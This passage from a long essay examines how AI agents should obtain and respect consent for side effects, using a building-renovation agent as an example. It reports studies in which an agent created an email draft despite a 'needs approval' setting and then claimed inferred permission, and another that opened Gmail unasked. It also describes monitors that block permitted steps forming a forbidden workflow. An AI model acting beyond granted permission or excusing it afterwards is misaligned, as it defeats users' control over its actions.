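The cause of the harm is the easiest part to overlook, and it decided *Vorster v Santam Insurance*, a South African case of 1972. Vorster was a passenger in one of two cars racing down a country road, and had bet ten rand on the race. When the car ahead slowed for a sharp bend, his driver tried to overtake and the cars touched. Vorster's car left the road at about 70 miles an hour and overturned, and he was badly hurt. The court held that he had accepted the mechanical hazards of the race, which the drivers could not immediately control, but not the drivers' negligence. The defence of consent failed because negligence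 had caused the crash. If a burst tyre had caused it instead, he would probably have received nothing. The court still left him to bear a third of his loss, because it thought he was as much to blame for the race as each of the two drivers.

Suppose F2 takes 14 hours, fewer than expected, but a contractor then discovers that he has drilled into the wrong wall and needs three more hours. Ana's total would be 17 hours, which is under her ceiling, but she agreed to the noise the job required and nobody mentioned mistakes. The agent should ask her again. To notice the problem, it has to record the cause of each hour of noise as well as the number of hours.

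The agent could have asked in advance for an hour or two to correct mistakes, since most building work involves some. A term excusing all negligence would go too far. American research regulations prohibit consent terms in which subjects waive their legal rights (Resnik and Parasidis, 2013, *Waiving legal rights in research*). A similar rule would suit the flats, so that Ana could accept more noise without giving up her claim for damages if somebody carelessly brings down her ceiling.

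Consent can only be so detailed, because people don't want to approve every hole that is drilled. The Encyclopedia reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of a general consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, though since 2018 American regulations have let people who give blood for one trial authorise its use in any future trial. Ana's consent doesn't need to specify the make of the drill, provided it is exact about Saturdays.

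### How agents ask their users for permission

Many AI agents are language models connected to tools for sending email, editing files or browsing the web. They often ask the user for permission, but they don't ask bystanders. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They were interested in rules that individual users can set, since a company's rule might not suit everyone. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would frustrate a user who books through a small travel agency, and it wouldn't help one who never wants to share her passport details.

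A permission system has to find out what the user intends, turn that into a rule and enforce it. In the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, users could state their wishes in ordinary sentences, choose from options such as "always", "once" and "never", label data as private, or write a rule or a program. Some systems used the user's choice as the rule or translated it by a fixed procedure. Others had a language model translate it, or had a model predict the rule from the task without asking the user for one. To enforce the rule, a system might use ordinary code, have another language model judge each action, or ask the user every time.

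Mistakes can enter at each stage. Suppose Ana writes, "No more than 18 hours, and never on Saturday mornings." A language model can easily turn this into a rule, but the rule might end the morning at eleven. The agent should therefore show Ana the rule to correct. Ordinary code is then the best way to enforce it, because code can check every booking against the rule and reject those that don't fit, whereas a language model might allow a Saturday morning booking if given a reason to treat it as an exception.

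Twelve of the 21 systems reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven expressed their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforced their rules predictably. None fully achieved all three. The commercial agents, which Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026, were often harder to control. With its email permission set to "Needs approval", Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes created a draft without asking and, when questioned, claimed it had inferred permission from the prompt. Users could prevent this only by cutting off the tool completely. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, the researchers found no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail without asking.

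Companies change these products often, so the details may already be out of date. But a permission setting can't keep an agent within a user's consent if a model decides when she has implicitly consented.

### Prompts that people stop reading

An agent could ask for approval before every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began making an automated check the default instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

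Anthropic published these figures to justify the change, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. A high approval rate also isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a programming session, one prompt displayed an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but that would not explain the decline.

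People clicked through consent requests long before they had AI agents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that showed the choice was voluntary, reduced the number who agreed. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. An interface designed to get users to agree could exploit the same habit.

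If the renovation agent asks Ana every evening whether it may drill the next day, she will probably be tapping "agree" without reading by the third week. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been ordinary changes of mind about how to write a program, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan. The agent should ask Ana once about F2 and ask again only if something would fall outside the scope. It can still tell her every evening when the drilling will start, as long as the message doesn't require an answer.

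### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even a careful user can approve something she has forbidden if the approval prompt describes only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks normal, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break her instruction.

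A running total is enough to detect some cases of this kind. A request for three hours of drilling looks the same on the seventh morning as on the first, but on the seventh it brings Ana's total from 18 hours to 21. Other cases are harder to detect. Suppose Ana lets the agent read her calendar on condition that the contractors never see it. To spare her the noise, the agent schedules the loudest work for when she is out and sends the contractors the schedule, which lets them work out when her flat is empty.

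Hossain and colleagues designed a Cumulative Consent Ledger to catch such cases. It records what the agent did without relying on the agent's own description. When the agent makes a file from other files, the new file inherits the history of all of them. Write L(z) for everything that file z descends from. A file z′ made from files z₁ to zₖ then satisfies

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This is deliberately cautious, since z′ may contain nothing from some of those files. In the flats, Ana's calendar would be part of the schedule's history. Before any action with outside consequences, a monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

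The person asked to approve an action sees the original instruction, the exact action and a sentence connecting it to what happened earlier, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four interfaces. Half of the requests broke the user's instruction, and the screen did not show whether an action was a violation.

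| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Full log in order of time, with the original instruction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference in results comes from how the facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger's advantage is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because they did not register it in advance. When a violation depended on a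 connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

Participants approved fewer legitimate requests as the interfaces became more detailed, so unsafe approvals may have dropped partly because people were more willing to say no. Violations are also likely to be much rarer in real use than one request in two, so people would have more reason to stop looking for them.

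People using the ledger didn't have to reconstruct the history, but they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The monitor did much better when it could block actions without asking anyone. In 120 test runs designed to tempt one agent into a forbidden action, the agent took one in 6 runs, down from 52. It also completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor relied on a record of the earlier steps. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when the record was complete, 51 when parts were missing, and only 16 with no record.

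For the flats, this suggests that code should count the hours of drilling and stop the work at Ana's limit. The agent should not rely on her to notice that tomorrow's three hours would exceed it. She is more useful for questions that code can't settle, such as whether the contractors' schedule reveals too much about when she is at home.

### Predicting the answer

Another way to spare people prompts is to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of personal data the assistant might share with another service, participants chose "always", "never", or a yes or no that applied only once. The researchers then built a program that predicted a person's answers from their earlier decisions, the decisions of similar people, and details such as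 age and concern about privacy.

The program was right 85.1 per cent of the time. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, roughly a quarter of the total, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9 per cent of the time. A program that granted every request would have been right 69 per cent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the data were permissions. But it would also have granted every request that people had refused, whereas Wu and colleagues' full model wrongly granted about 15 per cent of them.

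The test was also easier than real life because it included only "always" and "never" answers. It left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which are where predictions are most likely to be wrong. The program also learned from decisions that were often too generous. Participants who mistakenly thought the task required a piece of data agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time.

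An error rate like this may be better than a stream of prompts nobody reads when the data is low-risk, but with a harm limit, the agent would exceed the limits of about one in seven of the people who would have refused. The agent can use a prediction to decide which plan to describe to Ana first, but it still needs her answer. Wu and colleagues expect that users may have to stay involved, and their study covers only people's own data, not disturbances like drilling next to a neighbour's bedroom.

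### When Ana changes her mind

After 12 hours of drilling, Ana tells the agent that she can't stand any more. Her consent was valid while it lasted, so the agent has not wronged her so far. But F2 needs another 6 hours, and she no longer consents to them.

The agent's planner can't simply restore her 10-hour limit. She has already had 12 hours, so every possible plan would break it, including doing nothing, and the planner would have no permitted option to choose. The new limit should instead be

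max(10, hours so far) = 12.

This rules out any more loud noise in her flat. If she had withdrawn the waiver after 7 hours, the same formula would have returned her limit to 10, and the agent could still have caused 3 more hours of loud noise without her consent. The agent should therefore ask whether she is withdrawing the waiver or wants silence, and it might reasonably give her silence if that is easy.

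Nobody can give Ana back the 12 hours, and medical research has a similar problem with data and tissue samples. *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* covers studies in six countries that let people withdraw to different degrees. Participants could ask for no further contact but let researchers keep using their data and linking it to new health records, or they could stop the linking as well. They could also withdraw completely, although researchers could not remove data they had already analysed. The agent could similarly let Ana choose whether it should stop messaging her but carry on drilling, stop reading her calendar as well, or stop the work.

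Her withdrawal also has to reach everyone relying on her consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that other agents may carry on after a user changes her mind, because they still assume she agrees. In the flats, the contractor's scheduling software may have its own copy of Ana's permission, so the concrete breaker could still start at eight the next morning. It would be safer to keep one record of her consent and make every contractor check it before each session of loud work.

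Current systems handle revocation badly. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, they could find no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once granted. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when the user returned to them.

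Stopping at once can also be dangerous. In infection challenge studies, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out that a volunteer who leaves after being infected may put themselves and other people at greater risk. Suppose the contractors have opened up half of a load-bearing wall when Ana withdraws. Propping it up would take 2 hours of drilling, and finishing the job would take 6. The agent should have the contractors prop up the wall and then stop. It can't claim Ana's consent for those 2 hours unless she agreed to them earlier. The danger to everyone in the building justifies the 2 hours, but not the other 4.

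It would have been much better to tell her beforehand. *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* recommends explaining the limits of withdrawal when people first consent, and the agent could have said that stopping might take up to 2 more hours. It would then have to plan the work so that this stayed true. Let w(s) be the fewest hours of noise Ana would have to hear before the site was safe, starting from state s. The agent should use only plans in which

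w(s) ≤ 2 and h(s) + w(s) ≤ 18

in every state they might reach, where h(s) is the number of hours she has had so far. This might require extra props or a slower order of work, which would make F2 worth less than 70. Given the agent's conflict of interest, an engineer should decide whether the wall is really unsafe.

### Giving up the right to withdraw

The owner might offer Ana more money if she promised not to change her mind. Whether that promise could bind her depends on why people have a right to withdraw.

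The right to withdraw from medical research was once much narrower. The Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, allowed a subject to end an experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible. *The evolution of withdrawal* contrasts this with later views that subjects may withdraw unconditionally and without explanation. Ana could stop the drilling out of boredom under the later standard, but under the original she would have to show that it had become unbearable.

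Schaefer and Wertheimer (2011) observe in *The Right to Withdraw from Research* that guidelines almost everywhere recognise a participant's right to withdraw, but that few people had tried to justify it. They argue that the right protects participants who know less than the researchers, can't hedge against a bad outcome, face inherent uncertainty or might suffer an unwelcome invasion of their bodies, and that it helps the public to trust research. Most of this applies to Ana. The agent knows more about the work than she does, and she can't know what 18 hours of a concrete breaker will be like until she has heard some of it. But nobody is invading her body, so her case for an absolute right to withdraw is weaker than a patient's.

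Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that people may sometimes waive their right to withdraw, even from medical research. He thinks we should presume that people can waive their rights, and that a general wish to protect them from themselves does not justify stopping them. He considers whether research is special because a waiver might be exploitative, because researchers have intimate access to the body, or because the waiver is irreversible, and concludes that none of these makes the right inalienable. Spillman and Sade (2007) went further, arguing that volunteers for transplants of animal organs should be *required* to waive the right.

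The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a more cautious view and suggests that nobody may be able to waive the right to revoke consent to an intrusion on the body. It treats waivers that people can take back as less of a problem. Ana could, for example, tell the agent not to contact her about anything within the 18 hours unless she asks, which would spare her a lot of messages without committing her to anything.

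A binding promise could still be useful to Ana. If the owner won't start F2 without one, forbidding it would leave her with a slower renovation and no payment. Chwang's argument is strong when the promise is short and the harm is temporary. Ana could reasonably give up the right to stop the work for the two days when the wall is open, since stopping then would endanger her neighbours. A promise that covers all 18 hours is harder to defend, because she would be giving up the right before she knew how bad the noise was. The owner could let her hear the first few hours and then ask whether she wants to commit to the rest.

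## Asking many people one by one

So far the renovation agent has had to ask three people. Suppose the block has 200 residents, each with a limit of 10 hours of loud noise, and the agent asks each of them as carefully as it asked Ana. Its chances of going ahead with the work now depend mainly on whether it can keep the noise away from the people who refuse.

### When one refusal decides for everyone

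Suppose first that the job is to rewire the flats. The fast method causes 16 hours of drilling in a flat and the slow one 9, and hardly any of the noise reaches the neighbours. This harm is divisible, because the agent can spare one resident while others bear it. A resident's waiver is therefore enough to allow the fast method in that resident's flat, whatever the others decide. If each resident has a 98 per cent chance of agreeing, the agent can expect to use the fast method in about 196 flats and the slow one in the other four.

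Now suppose that the job is to lay foundations for a lift shaft in the courtyard. Hammering steel piles into the ground would cause 20 hours of noise in every flat, while screwing them in would take longer and cause 9. The agent can't hammer a pile for 199 flats and spare the 200th, so this harm is indivisible. It may hammer only if

20 ≤ dᵢ for every resident i.

The lowest limit in the building therefore applies, and a single refusal keeps it at 10. If n residents each agree independently with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is pⁿ.

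| Residents | Each agrees with probability 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13% | 82% |
| 2,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

To have an even chance of getting waivers from all 200 residents, the agent would need each of them to be about 99.65 per cent likely to agree. Even 98 per cent is optimistic, because someone who is in hospital or never opens the message hasn't waived anything. If 95 per cent of residents reply and 99 per cent of those say yes, the chance of getting all 200 is about five in a million.

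These figures assume that the residents decide independently, but neighbours influence one another. If they all follow the same popular neighbour, who agrees 98 per cent of the time, the agent gets everyone's consent 98 per cent of the time. If exactly four residents refuse each time, and every resident is equally likely to be one of them, each resident still agrees 98 per cent of the time, but the agent never gets everyone's consent. The average rate of agreement is therefore little help in predicting whether everyone will consent to an indivisible harm, unless the agent also knows how the residents' answers are correlated.

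If the agent asks one resident at a time and stops at the first refusal, it will write to about 49 people on average and nearly always fail to get everyone's consent. It should start with the residents most likely to refuse, since an early refusal means the others don't have to read about the piles.

Sometimes the agent can make an indivisible harm divisible by giving up some of its gain. Say that hammering is worth 500 points more than screwing, and that the contractors can keep one flat's noise under 10 hours by hanging acoustic screens outside it, which takes 20 points off the gain. Without screens, the expected gain is 1.8 per cent of 500, or about 9 points. With them, the agent can expect to screen four flats and gain about 420. It is usually worth looking for such a measure before trying to persuade the last few residents.

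The need for consent also affects how an agent would prefer to distribute harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The second option would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still choose it rather than violate one man's rights. The repairman could volunteer, but the manager couldn't get consent from 10,000 neighbours during a gas leak. An agent that needs a waiver for every limit it exceeds has a similar reason to concentrate the harm on one willing person. It also has a reason to spread harm so thinly that it exceeds nobody's limit and doesn't have to ask.

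### Holding out for payment

Hammering would save the owner £100,000. The 200 residents would need at least £200 each to accept the noise, or £40,000 in total, so any equal payment between £200 and £500 would leave everyone better off.

Suppose 199 residents have agreed to take £200 each if the plan goes ahead. The last resident can ask for £50,000, and the owner would still gain by paying it. Economists call this holding out. Other residents can foresee it, so nobody wants to sign early for a low price. If all 200 ask for £600 each, the total is £120,000, the owner screws in the piles instead, and the residents lose payments they would have been glad to get.

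Holding out is much less effective when the harm is divisible. A resident who demands £50,000 to accept the fast rewiring gets the slow rewiring instead, and work continues in the other flats.

The agent can't easily tell a resident who is holding out for more money from one who really can't bear 20 hours of hammering, because both say no. It could make everybody the same final offer, perhaps £400 each if all of them accept by Friday. Nobody would then gain by pretending to mind more than she does, if she believes the offer is final. But one person who really would need £5,000 still stops the plan, and she should be able to if her limit is there to protect her.

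### Paying afterwards instead of asking first

The owner could avoid the problem if he were allowed to hammer first and pay later, which Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to cross one another's moral boundaries whenever they pay full compensation, and gives two main reasons against it.

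One concerns who gets the benefit. Full compensation leaves the victim exactly as well off as if nobody had crossed the boundary. For the piles, that means £200 a resident, with the owner keeping the remaining £60,000. But £200 is the least a resident would accept, and in a voluntary exchange she might have got £350. Nozick calls the price they would have negotiated "market compensation", and he thinks negotiating is the only accurate way to find it.

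He rejects an exception that would suit an AI agent very well, under which people would pay the market price for things they use but only full compensation for damage they do as a side effect. His reason is that places to dump side effects are themselves resources with a price. By the same reasoning, the renovation uses up the quiet in Ana's flat just as it uses up steel, even though nobody set out to use the quiet.

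The other reason is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month afraid. Other people would be afraid too, including many who would never be hurt and so never be compensated. Nozick thinks this fear justifies prohibiting assault even with compensation. The argument doesn't apply to everything, since few people would be afraid that somebody might borrow their car and pay for the inconvenience. Most residents would probably be no more afraid of the piles, so the argument about price matters more for ordinary building noise.

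Nozick does not require prior consent in every case. SuperSummary's study guide, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, says he might permit a beneficial act with compensation when getting consent is impossible or would cost more than compensating the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reads this part of the book as treating a right, in itself, as a claim to compensation, which becomes a veto in practice when compensation is impossible or very hard to work out. The entry adds that this view fits poorly with other passages, in which Nozick says nobody may use people for other ends without their consent.

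On either reading, the number of residents alone doesn't excuse the owner from asking, since software can send 200 messages for almost nothing. The expense comes from residents who hold out. Counting that as a cost of negotiation would be risky, because an agent that bargained badly would then be allowed to skip consent altogether.

Paying afterwards also requires knowing who was harmed. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 people fall ill, about 10 of whom would have done so anyway, and no one can find out which. Someone could pay all 15 a third of the full amount, but the five victims would receive far too little and the other ten would receive money for an illness the chemical didn't cause. If the renovation released a dust of that kind, the owner could not rely on being able to compensate the victims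 properly.

### A right to refuse every risk

Noise from pile-driving is certain, but many side effects are only possible. Scaffolding makes burglary slightly easier, and each delivery lorry adds a little danger for people crossing the road. Nozick asked how likely a harm must be before risking it violates a person's right against it. Hansson argues that a right against any chance of harm "would make human society impossible", since driving through a town slightly raises the risk of death for everyone who lives there.

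Adding an exception for consent doesn't help much. Hansson argues that if people could impose risks only on those who agree, he could stop his neighbour from heating his house with coal, the neighbour could stop him from driving, and they would end up in "a society of stalemates". The stalemate is worst when every option carries some risk. One resident might veto the renovation because of the lorries, while another vetoes any delay because the old wiring could start a fire.

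The obvious fix is to require no consent for risks below some threshold. Nozick objected that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no natural place to set one. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers both a threshold and a duty to compensate for every infringement, and finds serious practical problems with each. It concludes that a right against risk looks untenable unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

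This is a serious problem for a theory that tries to derive the threshold from rights alone. It is less serious for an agent's designer, who has to choose a number and can consider the work's purpose, what the law allows and what people in the area normally put up with. The 10-hour noise limit is already a threshold of this kind. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for the level at which a risk of death starts to matter are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, though he stresses that the fact that people have accepted these levels doesn't make them acceptable.

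A low limit on the risk to each person does not keep the total harm low. An agent that gives 200 residents a one-in-a-million chance of death will almost certainly kill nobody. If copies of it do the same to ten million people, the expected number of deaths is ten, although no one's risk came close to the limit. A designer has to control that total separately, because no individual's refusal or consent will keep it low.

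### Why the clinic is a poor model

Hansson has also argued that informed consent doesn't carry over well from medicine to fields such as engineering and land-use planning, where decisions affect groups. Nobody can say exactly whom a factory or a motorway will affect, whereas a doctor knows who her patient is. A patient's refusal normally stops only his own treatment, while a refusal by one person near a planned motorway would stop it for everyone. Hansson's main objection is that under informed consent people are asked to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. He accepts that it can still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

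Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, compares the two fields by their aims, what people know about the risks, and exclusiveness. She calls scale one of the most prominent differences, since medicine typically treats one patient at a time, but she sets it aside.

For the flats, these objections aren't equally strong. The agent has a list of residents, so it can identify most of the people it affects, although it has no list of those who walk past the lorries. The veto is a real obstacle for the piles but not for the rewiring. The complaint about finished proposals applies to everything the agent has done so far, since it has only asked residents about F1, F2 and F3. But it could ask them what would make the work bearable before it plans anything. Somebody might suggest doing the piling in the school holidays, when half the families are away,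 and an agent can work out a new schedule in seconds, which is rarely possible at a public meeting with an engineer.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override that right. He then asks what would justify overriding it and works through five rules.

| | Others may expose a person to a risk only if | Hansson's objection |
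|---|---|---|
| 1 | the benefits outweigh it, whoever receives them | It sacrifices one person for others |
| 2 | it brings that person a greater benefit | It would stop nearly all traffic and technology |
| 3 | rule 2 is met, or several people share the same risk in a system whose benefits to that person outweigh it | People can exchange only risks of the same kind |
| 4 | it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | One class may bear nearly all the risk for a marginal gain |
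| 5 | that system is also equitable | (his preliminary proposal) |

The first rule is again the penalty on total noise. The second would let Ana block the rewiring of Ben's flat unless she gained from it herself. Under the third, residents could take turns, each putting up with the drilling next door and later having their own flat rewired. The fourth allows more complicated exchanges, such as Ana putting up with the noise of Ben's walls being knocked down while he puts up with scaffolding for her roof. It would also allow the ground floor to hear nearly all the noise and get only slightly better lighting while the top floor gets a lift, which the fifth rule forbids.

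This system seems right for the small daily impositions that nobody could negotiate. It does not require everyone to have the same number of hours, and it can account for differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk says such a system could be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A resident with severe migraines might get extra protection, because nine hours of drilling are far worse for her.

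The hardest cases for any such exchange involve people who gain nothing from it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when debris from an aeroplane hits him. Each of the ten million people in his position had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so it was bound to happen to someone.

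Endörfer writes about contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. In one version, people weigh their objections before anyone knows who will be hurt. Jeb's objection to air travel is then tiny, because he has to discount the loss of his arm by a factor of a million. Endörfer objects that this version can justify only compensation discounted in the same way, so if the loss of an arm called for £1 million, Jeb would be owed £1. The rival version counts the injury in full because somebody will almost certainly suffer it. This gives Jeb a proper claim to compensation, but it also seems to forbid air travel. Endörfer argues that compensation makes this version less restrictive than its critics think.

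Hansson could reply that Jeb benefits from other parts of the system, such as ambulances and roads. Jeb might, but somebody has to check, and an agent would find that difficult. To know whether its noise is part of a fair exchange for Ana, the agent would need a record of what she has put up with and received from everyone's projects, including its own. Keeping such a record on bystanders would itself be a serious side effect.

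Letting the agent or its owner judge whether the exchange is fair is also risky. Ana may agree that she comes out ahead on the whole and still not want 18 hours of drilling. Under Hansson's fifth rule, her refusal does not count separately once the system is fair. A better arrangement uses the exchange to justify the first 10 hours, which the agent may cause without asking, and requires her consent for the rest. *What is a fair distribution of risk?* similarly suggests first justifying the level and spread of an activity's risks, and then using a combination of consent, precaution and compensation for those who bear more risk than others.

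### What consent from millions has looked like

Online services have collected far more individual consents than any building project will. They could do so because one person's harm can usually be separated from another's, or at least the companies treat it that way. A person who rejects the terms doesn't use the service, and everyone else still can. Notice and choice, the rule behind most of these requests, therefore doesn't require unanimous consent, which gets harder to obtain as more people are asked.

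The trouble with asking people one by one is that one person has to answer thousands of requests. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American who read the policy of every new website she visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing it, and hardly anyone does. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* observes that cookie banners, which ask for permission to track visitors, have produced habituation instead of informed consent. People's responses also depend a good deal on which answer the banner selects in advance.

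Each request may look reasonable by itself. If each resident needs 15 minutes to read about the piles and reply, the agent uses 50 hours of the residents' time in total, which is modest for a large project. But twenty agents working in the same street would each make that calculation separately, and none would notice that a resident was getting twenty messages in a week.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even careful readers can't protect themselves by deciding about one organisation at a time. Too many organisations hold their data, and much of the harm comes from combining pieces that seemed harmless when people handed them over. Similarly, if ten agents each cause nine hours of noise and count only their own, each stays within a 10-hour limit, but the resident hears 90 hours. The limit needs to cover all the agents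 together, or at least each agent needs to know how much noise the others have caused.

Singh reports a different criticism from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She thinks that privacy norms should follow the context in which people share information, and that notice and choice hides those contexts. Data then moves between parts of a person's life that the person thinks of as separate. Longer notices wouldn't solve this, and a short one would have to leave out the details about who receives the data.

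The harms also can't always be divided between people as neatly as the companies suppose. In one of Singh's examples, an agent would post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's consent covers her own privacy, but the picture exposes her friends too, so the agent needs to ask them or crop them out. Cropping, like using acoustic screens for the piles, reduces the harm instead of relying on consent.

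### Leaving the bargaining to AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining were free, people would trade their way to an efficient use of resources whoever held the legal rights at the start. In practice, bargaining takes a lot of time and money, which is one reason governments set noise limits instead of leaving neighbours to make deals. Two recent works suggest that AI agents could change this. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier (2025) proposes that personal agents that know what their users want could negotiate over side effects on their behalf. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts in digital markets, but also to create new problems, including congestion.

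In the flats, each resident would have an agent with a record of her night shifts or violin lessons. The renovation agent could put a plan to all 200 residents at once, receive 200 different prices and revise the plan a hundred times in a morning. It could also handle conditional offers, such as "£300, provided that the hammering stops at four". Suppose this persuades nine in ten of the residents who would otherwise have refused. Each resident is then 99.8 per cent likely to agree, and the chance of unanimity rises from 1.8 to 67 per cent.

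Making it almost free to reach people and negotiate with them would be an enormous improvement. It would also weaken the excuse Nozick allows for acting first and paying afterwards, because the cost of negotiating would seldom be high enough to justify it.

But the plan would still fail one time in three, and holding out might get worse. A person may be too embarrassed to demand £50,000 from her neighbours' landlord, or too busy to argue. An agent that aims to get the best deal for her has neither problem. Making bargaining quick and easy doesn't give the agents a reason to reveal the lowest price that their users would accept. If all 200 agents conceal it, the owner's agent still can't tell a bluff from a genuine refusal.

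Asking each person for consent doesn't make their starting positions fair. A resident who is behind with her rent will accept noise for less than one who isn't, so an agent looking for the cheapest set of waivers will send any noise that can be divided among flats to the poorest ones. Residents with the best agents may also get better prices for the same hours. A common minimum price would reduce both problems, but it would also block some bargains that people would have liked.

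Human attention also remains scarce. When making an offer takes no effort, the renovation agent can propose a hundred plans instead of one, and so can every other agent in the street. A resident can leave all of them to her own agent, but if she never learns that it has traded away her Saturday mornings, she hasn't understood what she is giving up, and it is far from clear that an agent can consent for her. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which came out of a workshop of thirty experts in March 2026, suggests that an agent might ask its user only when it departs from what she expects. It leaves open how large a departure should trigger a question.

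The same experts write that agents acting for several people will need protocols for negotiation and group consent, and they ask whose consent should govern effects on bystanders. Bargaining between agents can't settle that for people who have no agent, or whose agent is never told about the plan. Nobody in the negotiation represents the passers-by outside the flats, and the 200 residents could all agree on a price for more lorries without anyone mentioning the people outside.

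## Consent given or presumed on someone else's behalf

The owner of the block gave the renovation agent its task, so he is its user. If he has an office on the ground floor, he can accept 30 hours of drilling there. But he can't accept even one extra hour on behalf of Ana, or of a nurse across the street who sleeps during the day and has never heard of the agent. Ana can answer for herself, but the agent can't ask the nurse until it knows she exists. Doctors, regulators and researchers have often needed consent from people they could not ask, and have tried several substitutes for it.

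### What the user can authorise

Agency law governs people who act for someone else, called the principal. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use it as a guide to the problems software agents may cause, although they don't think software should count as a legal agent. They quote the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, on an agent's power to affect "the principal's legal relations".

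That power can be broad. In one example, someone tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning and then picks up the phone. The assistant may reasonably choose a $150 courier over the $75 post, because authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the instruction to cover. The renovation agent could choose a drilling firm for the owner in the same way. But this implied authority only fills gaps in the owner's instructions, and he had no right to waive Ana's limit.

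Agency law also protects third parties, but mainly those who make contracts through an agent. If the agent hides that it is buying for somebody else, the seller can hold the agent to the contract. The aim is to let the seller judge whether the buyer can pay before agreeing to the deal. The nurse is not entering into a deal, and although telling her who owns the block would help her make a complaint, the drilling would still wake her.

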